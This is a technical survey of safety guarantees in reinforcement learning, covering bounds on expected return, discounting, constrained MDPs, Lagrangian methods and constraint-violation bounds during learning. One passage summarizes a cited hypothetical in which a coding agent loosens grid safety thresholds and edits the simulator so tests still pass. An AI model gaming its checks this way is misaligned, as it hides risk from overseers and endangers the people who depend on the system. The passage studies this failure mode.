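# Constraint-violation and risk-sensitive guarantees in reinforcement learning, compared with bounds on expected return

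## What a bound on expected return promises, and what it allows

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from a numerical reward. Developers use it to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models. Most of its theory concerns average reward. The usual guarantee is that, under stated conditions, a trained agent's average reward comes close to the best possible average. An agent can satisfy this guarantee and still occasionally do something disastrous. Researchers have therefore developed other kinds of guarantee, chiefly limits on the expected amount of a separate safety cost and criteria based only on the worst outcomes.

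### Policies, returns and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. One run of the policy from start to finish is an episode, and its return is the sum

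r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Each later step thus counts a little less than the one before. The discount keeps the sum finite: if every reward lies between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Because the environment is random, the return differs from episode to episode, and J(π) denotes its average.

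A value function gives the average return that a policy will collect from each state. The optimal value function, V*, gives the highest average return that any policy can achieve from each state. An agent that knows V* and how the environment works can act optimally by acting greedily on V*, which means choosing, in each state, the action with the highest expected sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state.

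### A near-optimality bound

In practice an agent has only an estimate of V*, usually a neural network. In 1994 Singh and Yee proved, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, that small errors in the estimate cannot lead to arbitrarily bad performance. If the estimate is within e of V* in every state, acting greedily on it loses at most 2γe/(1−γ) in expected return from any starting state.

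The proof starts from the state where the loss is largest, L. Let a be the best action there and b the action the greedy policy takes. Under the estimate, b looked at least as good as a. The estimate can overstate the value of what follows b by at most e, and understate the value of what follows a by at most e. Both errors concern the next state, so they are weighted by γ, and choosing b over a adds at most 2γe to the loss. From the next state on, the greedy policy loses at most L, also weighted by γ. Hence L ≤ 2γe + γL, and solving for L gives the bound.

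With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, the permitted loss is 19.8 out of a maximum return of 100. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this amplification of error as a 1% error in values becoming at most a 198% error in the policy's value, and calls the bound "pessimistic but finite". With a maximum return of 100, a 1% error means e = 1 and gives a bound of 198, although no policy can lose more than 100. Once e passes about 0.5, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss and so rules nothing out.

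Computing e directly is also impossible, as Singh and Yee point out, because it requires knowing V*. But an algorithm can measure how much its estimate changes under one more round of updating. If the largest change is c, then e is at most c/(1−γ). This puts a second factor of 1/(1−γ) into the bound, so at γ = 0.99 the maximum guaranteed loss is 19,800 times c.

The argument relies little on averaging. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves the same expression for policies that replace the average over next states with a risk measure, a number that can give bad outcomes extra weight. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* extends the analysis to tasks scored by their worst case. Whether a bound allows disasters therefore depends on the quantity it bounds, which here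 is an average, rather than on its form.

### What a gap of ε leaves room for

Suppose a theorem guarantees that J(π) is within ε of the best achievable average. A policy could match the optimum except that, with probability p per episode, it also suffers a disastrous loss of size M. Its average would fall short by pM, so it would satisfy the guarantee whenever p ≤ ε/M. With ε = 1 and M = 1,000, the guarantee allows one such loss per thousand episodes. A system that ran a million episodes a day could have a thousand of these losses daily and still satisfy it.

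An episode can lose 1,000 only if the reward scale allows large penalties. On the scale from 0 to 1, an episode can lose at most 100, and the bound of 19.8 allows a policy that earns nothing in 19.8% of episodes and the full 100 in the rest.

The disaster rate can exceed even ε/M, because a policy can offset its disasters with higher returns in other episodes. Suppose the optimal policy is cautious and earns 90 in every episode, while a reckless policy earns 100 in most episodes and −900 in the others. If disasters occur in 1.1% of episodes, the reckless policy averages 89, which is within ε = 1 of the optimum, but its disaster rate is eleven times ε/M.

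### Harm that comes late

Discounting loosens the guarantee further. A loss of 1,000 at step 500 is weighted by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066, so it reduces the return by only about 6.6. A gap of ε = 1 then permits it in about 15% of episodes. From step 688 onward, the same loss counts for less than 1, so a policy can incur it in every episode and still meet the bound.

These settings are common. *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) gives 0.99 as a common choice for simulated robot-control tasks, and notes that developers nearly always discount even when they care about the undiscounted total. Its tasks ran for up to 2,000 steps, and lower discount factors improved the final undiscounted performance on all of them. So a developer may have practical reasons to discount more heavily than the real goal warrants. Safety research has the same mismatch. In the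 experiments of *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), the implementations train their value functions on discounted targets, but the evaluation uses undiscounted totals.

One principled defense of discounting, given in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), treats it as a constant risk that the agent will not survive to collect later rewards. A discount factor of 0.99 is then right for later harm too if the episode really has a 1% chance of ending at each step, but not if the system keeps running.

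The discount can also change which policy is optimal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives a condition under which the optimal discounted policy circles forever without reaching its goal. For example, a route to the goal might take five steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while a loop costs 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, the discounted cost is 11.4 for the route and 10 for the loop, so the optimal policy takes the loop. Singh and Yee had already warned, for this reason, that a policy with a small loss in discounted reward need not be close to succeeding.

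Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) argue in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that researchers often overlook the discount factor's effect on the learned policy, and they give an example in which the choice of discount factor affects risk. One target pays 70 or nothing with equal chances, and a more distant one pays 40 or 30, with the same average of 35. At γ = 0.8, an agent that maximizes expected return values the gamble at 17.9 and the safer target at 3.0, and the gamble is its best choice among the six targets.

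### When the optimum is itself harmful

If the reckless policy above has disasters in exactly 1% of its episodes, it averages 90, the same as the cautious one. It is then optimal too, and no value of ε excludes it. A smaller ε puts a tighter limit on rare, harmful departures from a good optimum, but it does not help when the optimum itself is harmful because the reward undervalues the harm.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) describes a small driving task in which a short route to the target crosses three hazard cells and a long detour avoids them. The short route has the higher expected reward, so an agent with ε = 0 always takes it and crashes in about 27% of drives.

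Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) argue in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* that with a larger penalty for crashing, an optimal policy will generally avoid the dangerous states, but the designer still won't know how probable the danger is. They also doubt that every harm belongs on the same scale as the reward. In their example, the return is the yield of a chemical plant, and too much pressure may make the plant explode. They prefer to measure the probability of ever entering such an error state separately from the return, without discounting it.

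A penalty also requires the designer to have thought of the harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. This raises both the reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer can usually patch any one such failure after finding it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list in advance. Their formal result requires strong assumptions, including that the value of one outcome (or one group of similar outcomes) gives no information about the value of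 another. Where these assumptions hold, competent optimization causes the catastrophe while simple or random behavior is safe, so a tighter near-optimality bound on the wrong reward would be cause for concern.

If the expected evaluation that an agent maximizes differs from the right one by at most Δ for every feasible policy, the resulting policy scores at most 2Δ below the best feasible policy on the right evaluation. In this sense, a nearly correct reward does only a little damage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) emphasizes that the error must be small for every feasible policy, since an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimization finds. The 2Δ limit also does not establish safety if the evaluation taken as right is itself an expectation that represents severe outcomes poorly.

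Distance from the optimum is an odd measure of harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a result stated relative to the optimum does not show whether an outcome is beneficial or detrimental. They propose comparing performance with the value attained if the agent is not deployed. In their grid-world example, that baseline is about 7.8, and no policy can earn more than 10. A near-optimality bound with a gap above 2.2 therefore cannot show that deploying the agent is better than not deploying it. With their discount factor of 0.9, the greedy-policy bound reaches that gap when the value error is only about 0.12. Performance in their definition is still an expected return, so it can be high even when the agent has a small chance of causing a disaster.

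### Three sources of chance

Many guarantees hold "with high probability", and the phrase can refer to quite different things.

The same policy in the same environment will produce different returns in different episodes because the transitions are random. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls this variation internal uncertainty. J(π) averages over it, including the disasters in the ε/M calculation.

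The data also vary, because a developer trains or tests on a finite sample of episodes, and a different sample might have produced a different policy or verdict. A guarantee's confidence failure probability, η, is the chance, over such samples, that the guarantee is false. *SPoRt* (2025) contains a simple case: if N independent test episodes all pass a safety check, the probability of a violation in a new episode is at most p, with η = (1−p)^N. For a limit of one violation per thousand episodes, 1,000 clean tests give only 63% confidence, and 95% confidence requires 2,995.

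Finally, the environment may be unknown or may differ between deployments, which the survey calls parametric uncertainty. In the driving task of Löhr and colleagues, the agent plans from a fixed data set with few observations of the hazard cells. If the data include no crashes, the estimated crash probability is zero. An agent that optimizes conditional value at risk, a measure of the worst outcomes, then still drives into the hazard because its model includes no crashes to avoid. Only the agent that considered every crash probability compatible with the data always took the detour.

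*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) separates chance within an episode, variation between environments, and error from the collected data. In its simplest example, an agent must take five steps and may slip at each with probability p, so it succeeds with probability (1−p)⁵. That is 95% when p is 0.01 and 59% when p is 0.1. If the two environments are equally common, the overall average is 77%, which describes neither. The paper's certificates instead guarantee, with 99% confidence over the collected data, that the policy reaches a chosen level of average performance in at least a certain share of environments. Suppose the level is 80% success and the share is 90%. The policy could then fail in one episode out of five in 90% of environments and in every episode in the other 10%. There is also a 1% chance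 that the data were misleading and the certificate is false.

The greedy-policy bound, by comparison, applies to one fixed environment and takes the accuracy of the value estimate as given, so it doesn't account for unlucky data or an unfamiliar environment. It constrains only the average return across episodes. Every other bound can be examined the same way, by checking which of these sources of chance it covers and the worst behavior it still permits.

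## Constrained Markov decision processes: limits on average cost

A designer who relies on a near-optimality bound must express every harm as a deduction from reward. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) measures harm separately and limits its average amount. Eitan Altman set out the theory in his 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the CMDP as the prevalent model in safe reinforcement learning.

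### Costs, budgets and feasible policies

A CMDP adds two things to an ordinary Markov decision process: a cost for each step and a budget d. The cost might be 1 whenever a robot enters a forbidden area and 0 otherwise, or it might measure damage. The total cost of an episode is

C = c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

where cₜ is the cost at step t. E[C] denotes the average of C over the episodes that a policy produces. The policy is feasible if E[C] ≤ d, and the agent's task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected return J(π). Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give the general form, in which each kind of harm has its own cost function and budget and a feasible policy must keep within all of them. If a budget is lower than the cost of every available behavior, no feasible policy exists.

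E[C] averages over random transitions, the policy's random choices, and the states in which episodes start. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) illustrates the effect of averaging over starting states with a two-state example. Only the first step counts, and the agent's average safety score must be at least 0. An agent that starts on the right always scores +1. An agent that starts on the left can stay and score 0, or move right, which earns more reward but scores −1. If half of all episodes start on the left, the agent may move right in every one of them, because the starts on the right offset the harm. If 80% start on the left, it must stay with probability at least 75%. The harm the constraint permits from one starting state therefore depends on how often episodes start in the others.

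### Solving a small problem exactly

When the states and actions are finite in number and the developer knows the transition probabilities, linear programming can find the best feasible policy. This takes a change of variables. Expected cost is not a linear function of the policy's action probabilities, because a different action now also changes which states the agent visits later. The solver therefore works with the policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of discounted time that the agent spends taking action a in state s:

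x(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1−γ makes the shares add up to 1. Expected return and expected cost are now both weighted sums of these shares:

J(π) = Σ x(s,a) r(s,a) / (1−γ)

E[C] = Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) / (1−γ)

The shares also have to be consistent with the way the environment moves. For each state s, the time spent there must equal the time that comes from starting there plus the time that comes from arriving there:

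Σₐ x(s,a) = (1−γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′)

where μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s. The objective, the budget and these balance equations are all linear, so a standard solver can find the best x. The policy follows from it directly: in state s, choose action a with probability x(s,a) divided by the total share of s.

This construction also shows that memory does not help. Even a policy that uses the whole history has an occupancy measure, and a memoryless policy with the same measure has the same expected return and cost. The method is impractical for large problems because it needs a known model and one equation per state. Developers of robot controllers and language models therefore have to use learning algorithms.

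### Why the best policy may randomize

Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. The safe action earns 0 and costs 0, the reckless action earns 10 and costs 100, and the budget for expected cost is 10. If the agent takes the reckless action with probability x, its expected return is 10x and its expected cost is 100x, so the budget requires x ≤ 0.1. The optimal policy sets x = 0.1, which gives an expected return of 1 and an expected cost of 10. This policy meets the budget on average, even though about one episode in ten costs 100, which is ten times the budget.

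A deterministic policy, which never randomizes, must always choose the safe action and so earns nothing. With K budgets, some optimal policy mixes at most K+1 deterministic policies, a result that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* derives from a theorem about convex sets. For long-run average costs, *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) shows that only the budgets that bind need to be counted in K, and that one random draw at the start is enough to select the deterministic policy to follow.

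Randomized policies have practical drawbacks. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions that they raise questions of accountability and explanation in autonomous driving. But requiring a deterministic policy can greatly reduce reward and makes the problem harder to solve. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that even checking whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP.

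The timing of the random choices also affects safety, but a limit on average cost does not account for it. Suppose an episode has ten steps, and each reckless step earns 1 and costs 10, without discounting. An agent could draw once at the start and be reckless throughout the episode with probability 10%, or it could draw afresh at each step with the same probability. Both policies have an expected return of 1 and an expected cost of 10. With the single draw, 10% of episodes cost 100. With separate draws, about 26% of episodes exceed the budget, but only about one in 600 costs 50 or more. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) treats a small number of random draws as an aesthetic advantage, but in this example drawing only once concentrates the harm in a few very bad episodes.

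### What the budget guarantees

A limit on average cost does restrict bad episodes somewhat, provided that cost is never negative. Episodes that cost at least b contribute at least b × Pr(C ≥ b) to the average, and the other episodes cannot pull it back down. Hence

Pr(C ≥ b) ≤ d/b

which is Markov's inequality. With a budget of 10, at most half of all episodes can cost 20 or more, at most 10% can cost 100 or more, and at most 1% can cost 1,000 or more. The optimal policy in the safe/reckless example reaches the 10% limit exactly, so no stronger guarantee follows from the budget alone. For b at or below d the inequality gives no information.

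Discounting weakens this guarantee just as it weakens a near-optimality bound. C is the discounted cost, so at γ = 0.99 a budget of 10 allows a cost of 1,000 at step 500 of every episode.

The limit d/b resembles the limit ε/M that a near-optimality bound places on disasters of size M. The limit ε/M fails when a policy offsets its disasters with higher returns in other episodes, but d/b still holds because reward cannot offset cost in a constrained MDP.

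An optimal policy will usually incur cost up to the budget d in exchange for more reward. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if every policy that maximizes reward alone exceeds the budget, then every optimal constrained policy has a cost exactly equal to the budget. If a constrained policy had a cost below the budget, mixing in a small enough amount of an unconstrained optimal policy would increase the expected return while keeping the cost within the budget, so the original policy could not have been optimal. A developer should therefore set d to the amount of harm they expect to occur, since a capable agent will not leave a safety margin on its own.

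Such a policy also has no room for error, so Jain, Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs*, aim for a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best feasible value and whose constraint violation is at most ε. In the safe/reckless example, ε = 1 would permit the reckless action in 11% of episodes.

### Turning the limit into a price

Most learning algorithms for CMDPs replace the limit with a penalty. They use the Lagrangian, which charges a price λ ≥ 0 for each unit of expected cost above the budget and gives a credit at the same rate for each unit below it:

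L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(E[C] − d)

For a fixed λ, maximizing L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. In the safe/reckless example, the reckless action is worth 10 − 100λ and the safe action is worth 0, so the agent always chooses the reckless action if λ is below 0.1 and the safe action if λ is above 0.1.

For any λ, the maximum of L is an upper bound on the expected return of every feasible policy, because the constraint term in L adds zero or a positive amount to a feasible policy's return. In the example, this bound is 10 − 90λ for λ up to 0.1 and 10λ for larger λ. It is lowest at λ = 0.1, where it equals 1, the expected return of the best feasible policy. The difference between the lowest upper bound and the constrained optimum is called the duality gap, and here it is zero.

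Many optimization problems have a positive duality gap, and the usual proof of a zero gap requires convexity, which reinforcement learning lacks when the variables are action probabilities. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap is still zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the budget. Their proof uses the fact that any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. A budget halfway between two others therefore allows at least the average of their best returns, so the best return is a concave function of the budget. This concavity and the existence of a policy strictly below the budget together imply a zero gap. The theorem does not cover a budget of zero, because no policy can have a negative cost, but linear programming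 duality still gives a zero gap for finite problems.

The slope of that curve at d is the optimal multiplier λ. In the example, raising the budget from 10 to 11 increases the best expected return from 1 to 1.1, which matches λ = 0.1. Jain and colleagues also prove an upper limit on λ. Let ζ be the largest margin by which any policy can stay below the budget. At the optimal λ, the policy with that margin has λζ added to its return, and the total cannot exceed the constrained optimum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that optimum is at most 1/(1−γ), so λ is at most 1/(ζ(1−γ)). At γ = 0.99, this limit is 20 for a margin of 5 and 1,000 for a margin of 0.1, so a barely attainable budget can require a very large penalty.

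The zero-gap theorem applies to the set of all policies. For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the loss shrinks as the network's approximation improves. However, an error of ε in the action probabilities can become ε/(1−γ) in the occupancy measure, a hundredfold increase at γ = 0.99. The theorem also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a positive duality gap, in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

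### What a constraint adds to a penalty

Choosing a penalty directly is difficult because the λ that gives the penalized problem the same optimal value depends on the rewards and the environment, while the budget depends only on how much harm is acceptable. Suppose the reckless action in the example earned 20 instead of 10. The right λ would double to 0.2, but the budget would still be 10. A designer who had fixed λ at 0.1 would get an agent that is reckless in every episode, with an average cost of 100.

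With a constraint, the algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ during training. After each round, it increases λ if the measured cost was above the limit and decreases it, though never below zero, if the cost was below the limit. If λ never stops growing, it is often because no policy can meet the limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, tested this approach on a classification task, outside reinforcement learning. They required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalty coefficients, spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for updating λ, 15 did. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable coefficient.

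They also argue that a stated limit makes developers more accountable. Anyone can check whether a model meets it, and raising it is a visible change to the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient can pass for routine tuning. They accept that a penalty may be better for preferences with no clear threshold. They also concede that constrained training can oscillate and that a limit met on the training data may not hold on new data. Their case is about how designers specify and check a requirement. The guarantee is no stronger, because a policy that keeps its average cost at 10 has the same bad episodes whether a penalty or a constraint produced it.

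### When the right price has wrong answers

Even knowing the optimal λ exactly may not be enough to find a feasible policy. In the safe/reckless example, at λ = 0.1, the reckless action has a penalized reward of 10 − 10 = 0, the same as the safe action. Every policy is therefore optimal for the penalized problem, including the always-reckless policy, whose average cost is ten times the budget.

The penalized problem at the optimal λ commonly has at least one optimum that does not solve the CMDP. This happens whenever the CMDP can only be solved by randomizing, because an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the belief that the right penalty weight is enough the "scalarization fallacy" and draws a comparison with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy breaks even,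 but only random play remains safe once the opponent can respond. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) includes constrained problems in a class of goals that, in general, no single fixed reward function can express.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a minimum requirement instead of a budget. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. The agent receives a bonus in each region, and these bonuses play the role of λ. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base and cannot meet both requirements. If one bonus is above 1 and higher than the other, the agent never leaves that region. If both equal 1, every location gives the same reward and all policies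 are optimal, so the bonuses give the agent no reason to choose the right one.

Training therefore tends to switch between policies. In the safe/reckless example, suppose each update changes λ by 0.001 times the difference between the episode's cost and the budget. A reckless episode raises λ by 0.09 and a safe one lowers it by 0.01. Over a long run these changes must balance, so the agent has nine safe episodes for every reckless one, which is the optimal ratio. But the policy at any moment is either always safe or always reckless, so a developer who deploys the latest version gets one of those two.

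Paternain and colleagues concluded in 2019 that algorithms of this kind converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. The 2021 paper, by the same four researchers, shows that the average over training can approach the optimum while the policies themselves never settle. Whether they settle may depend on how fast λ changes relative to the policy. In a simple simulation in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, the policy kept swinging between its extremes when λ changed more slowly than the policy, and converged, although slowly and with oscillations, when λ changed faster. According to the post, papers that update the two at different speeds usually change λ more slowly.

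One remedy is to save the policies from training and draw one at random for each episode. This reproduces the mixture, but storing a long sequence of large neural networks is impractical, and averaging their parameters does not average their behavior. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues train a single policy that takes λ as an input, and they keep updating λ after deployment. They prove that, under their assumptions, the agent's long-run average then meets every requirement with probability one. In a simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. The deployed λ works as a running tally of how far the agent has fallen short. If the requirement were a safety budget, a run of safe episodes would lower λ, and with it the penalty for harm, until the agent could act recklessly for another episode and still stay within the budget.

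## Bounds on constraint violation while the agent is still learning

Linear programming can find the best feasible policy when the developer knows how the environment works. An agent without this knowledge has to learn by acting, and it may cause harm before it learns which actions to avoid. Theorists therefore also bound the total constraint violation over training.

### Regret and cumulative violation

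The usual setting has K training episodes of H steps each, without discounting. The reward and the cost of each step lie between 0 and 1. Before episode k, the agent uses its data from earlier episodes to choose a policy πₖ. Its regret is the expected return it gives up over all K episodes compared with the best feasible policy π*:

Regret = Σₖ [J(π*) − J(πₖ)]

Let vₖ be the expected cost of πₖ minus the budget d. A positive vₖ is a constraint violation, and a negative vₖ means that the policy stayed below the budget. Papers add these numbers up in two ways:

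signed total = Σₖ vₖ

positive total = Σₖ max(0, vₖ)

The safe/reckless example shows the difference. The reckless action has a return of 10 and a constraint cost of 100, the cost budget is 10, and the best feasible policy has an expected return of 1. Suppose an agent acts safely in episodes 1 and 3 and takes the reckless action with probability 20% in episodes 2 and 4.

| Episode | Expected return | Regret | Expected cost | vₖ | max(0, vₖ) |
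|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 4 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Two of the four policies had twice the permitted expected cost, but the regret and the signed total are both zero because the safe episodes cancel the unsafe ones. The positive total is 20 because it counts only the excess over the budget.

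*Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that a bound on the positive total also limits the number of unsafe episodes, which a bound on the signed total does not. If the positive total is at most √K, it is at most 1,000 after a million episodes, so at most 1,000 of the policies can exceed the budget by 1 or more.

Both totals use expected costs, so an agent that follows the optimal policy in every episode has a positive total of zero despite its reckless episodes.

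### Which algorithms rule out cancellation

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analyzed four algorithms for environments with finitely many states and actions. All four are optimistic, meaning they use the most favorable estimates compatible with the data, so the agent tries actions it knows little about. Two, OptCMDP and OptCMDP-bonus, solve a constrained problem by linear programming before each episode. Their positive totals, for both regret and violation, grow at most in proportion to √K. The other two, OptDual-CMDP and OptPrimalDual-CMDP, adjust a Lagrange multiplier λ, the weight given to cost. For these, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed totals, also in proportion to √K.

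The difference comes from how the algorithms enforce the budget. With linear programming, every policy meets the budget in the optimistic model, so its true violation is at most the model's error in estimating its cost. The sum of these errors over training grows only as √K. With a multiplier method, λ tracks the signed total. Apart from estimation errors, this total is at most the final λ divided by the step size, so an upper limit on λ limits the signed total but not the positive total. In the safe/reckless example, if the agent has nine safe episodes for every reckless one, the signed total stays near zero while the positive total rises by 90 every ten episodes.

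Multiplier methods are nevertheless the usual choice for large problems because they need less computation. Müller and colleagues proved the first bound on the positive totals for a primal-dual algorithm, which updates the policy and λ together. Their bound grows as K^0.93. For the bound on average violation per episode to fall tenfold, K must grow by a factor of about 10¹⁴, compared with 100 for a √K bound. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) improves the regret bound to √K without allowing cancellation and also bounds the positive total of violations.

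### The average policy and the last policy

Many primal-dual theorems concern the random mixture of all K training policies. The mixture's expected cost is the average of the policies' expected costs, so dividing a bound on the signed total violation by K gives a bound on the mixture's violation.

The same bound does not apply to the last policy, which is the one developers usually deploy. In the four-episode example, the mixture has an expected cost of exactly 10, but the last policy has an expected cost of 20. Drawing one policy from the mixture and keeping it does not solve the problem either, because half of the draws would give a policy that stays over budget.

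Müller and colleagues use regularization to make the last policy converge. They add a randomness bonus to the reward, along with a separate term that pulls λ toward zero, and a parameter τ sets the strength of both. In the safe/reckless example, the probability of the reckless action changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping at λ = 0.1. At τ = 1, the solution has λ ≈ 0.122, and the agent takes the reckless action in about 10.1% of episodes. Its expected cost exceeds the budget by τλ, or about 0.12. A smaller τ reduces this excess, but the swings take longer to die out.

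Müller and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where they made the reward conflict with the constraint. The standard primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout training, and changing its learning rate changed the frequency of its oscillations but not their size. Regularization made the oscillations smaller. The standard algorithm did better on the signed totals, so comparing the methods on those totals would have favored the less safe one.

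*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) extends guarantees for the last policy to environments too large for an agent to learn about each state separately. For small environments, it also reduces the number of episodes needed for an error of ε from order 1/ε¹⁴ to order 1/ε⁶. The bound is still far from practical, since it can grow as H¹⁶, where H is the length of an episode, so doubling H can multiply it by 65,536. It also contains an error term that more data cannot remove, which depends on how well the chosen type of policy can represent the ideal updates.

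### Zero violation with a known safe policy

Without further assumptions, no algorithm can explore an unknown environment and never violate the constraint, because at first the agent has no evidence about which actions are safe. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, therefore assume that the developer already has a strictly safe policy π⁰, whose expected cost c⁰ is below the budget. The difference m = d − c⁰ is its safety margin. Their algorithm OptPess-LP combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost. In each episode, it does the following:

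1. It estimates the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes. For each action in each state, it also computes an error range that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action there.
2. It adds a multiple of the error range to each estimated reward, which encourages exploration, and to each estimated cost, which discourages exploration that might be unsafe.
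3. It computes the pessimistic cost of π⁰. If this is at least halfway from c⁰ to d, the agent runs π⁰ again to collect more data.
4. Otherwise, it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest optimistic return among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d, and the agent runs that policy.

With probability at least 1 − η, the true values lie within their error ranges throughout training. When they do, the pessimistic cost of every policy is at least its true expected cost, so every policy that passes the test in step 4 is within the budget. π⁰ is safe by assumption. The agent therefore violates the constraint in none of the K episodes.

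The price is slower learning. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for S states and A actions the regret is at most

H³√(S³AK)/m + H⁵S³A/min(m, m²)

The margin m is in the denominator because pessimism can exclude the optimal policy. Suppose the optimal policy's true cost is d and its pessimistic cost is d + e. If we ignore the pessimism in the estimate for π⁰, the agent could get back within the budget by using π⁰ with probability about e/m, since each 1% of probability moved to π⁰ lowers the cost by about 1% of m. This can lower the expected return by as much as He/m. Liu and colleagues compensate by adding a term proportional to 1/m to the reward bonus in step 2, and this term carries over into the regret bound.

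Part of the second term covers the early episodes, in which the agent repeats π⁰. The agent cannot try anything else until the errors shrink to about half of the margin m. Because the errors shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, this takes a number of episodes proportional to 1/m².

The safety guarantee applies from the first episode, but the regret bound is uninformative at first. With ten states, five actions, ten steps and a margin of 1, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible regret for roughly the first 130 million episodes, even without the omitted constants and logarithms.

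### Bounded violation without a safe policy

Liu and colleagues propose OptPess-PrimalDual for developers who do not have a safe policy. The developer only needs to know a cost c⁰, below the budget d, that some policy achieves, and does not need to know the policy itself. The agent uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. The pessimism comes from lowering the budget by an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, and the algorithm updates λ using this reduced budget.

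The regret again grows as √K/m, while the violation stays below a constant that does not depend on K. Estimation errors and the growth of λ could each add a violation of order √K, but the budget reductions also add up to order √K and offset them. The agent violates the constraint in early episodes and compensates by being more cautious later.

This is a bound on the signed total, so it allows cancellation. The algorithm also picks a single best action in each state rather than randomizing, so in the safe/reckless example it can approach the best average return only by being reckless in about a tenth of episodes. Each reckless episode has a violation of 90, so the positive total grows without limit while the signed total stays bounded.

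The constant can also be very large, because it allows the greatest possible violation in each of the first H⁴S³A/m² episodes (times a logarithmic factor). That is at least 50 million episodes for the small environment with ten states. OptPess-LP needs more knowledge in advance but gives a much stronger guarantee, while OptPess-PrimalDual avoids linear programming and needs less computation.

### Larger environments

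OptPess-LP solves a linear program whose size grows with the number of states. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) remove this dependence for environments whose rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in n known features of each state and action. Their algorithm also needs a strictly safe policy. In each episode, it repeatedly halves the range of candidate λ values to find a small one at which the pessimistic cost is within the budget. If even the largest candidate fails, the agent runs the safe policy.

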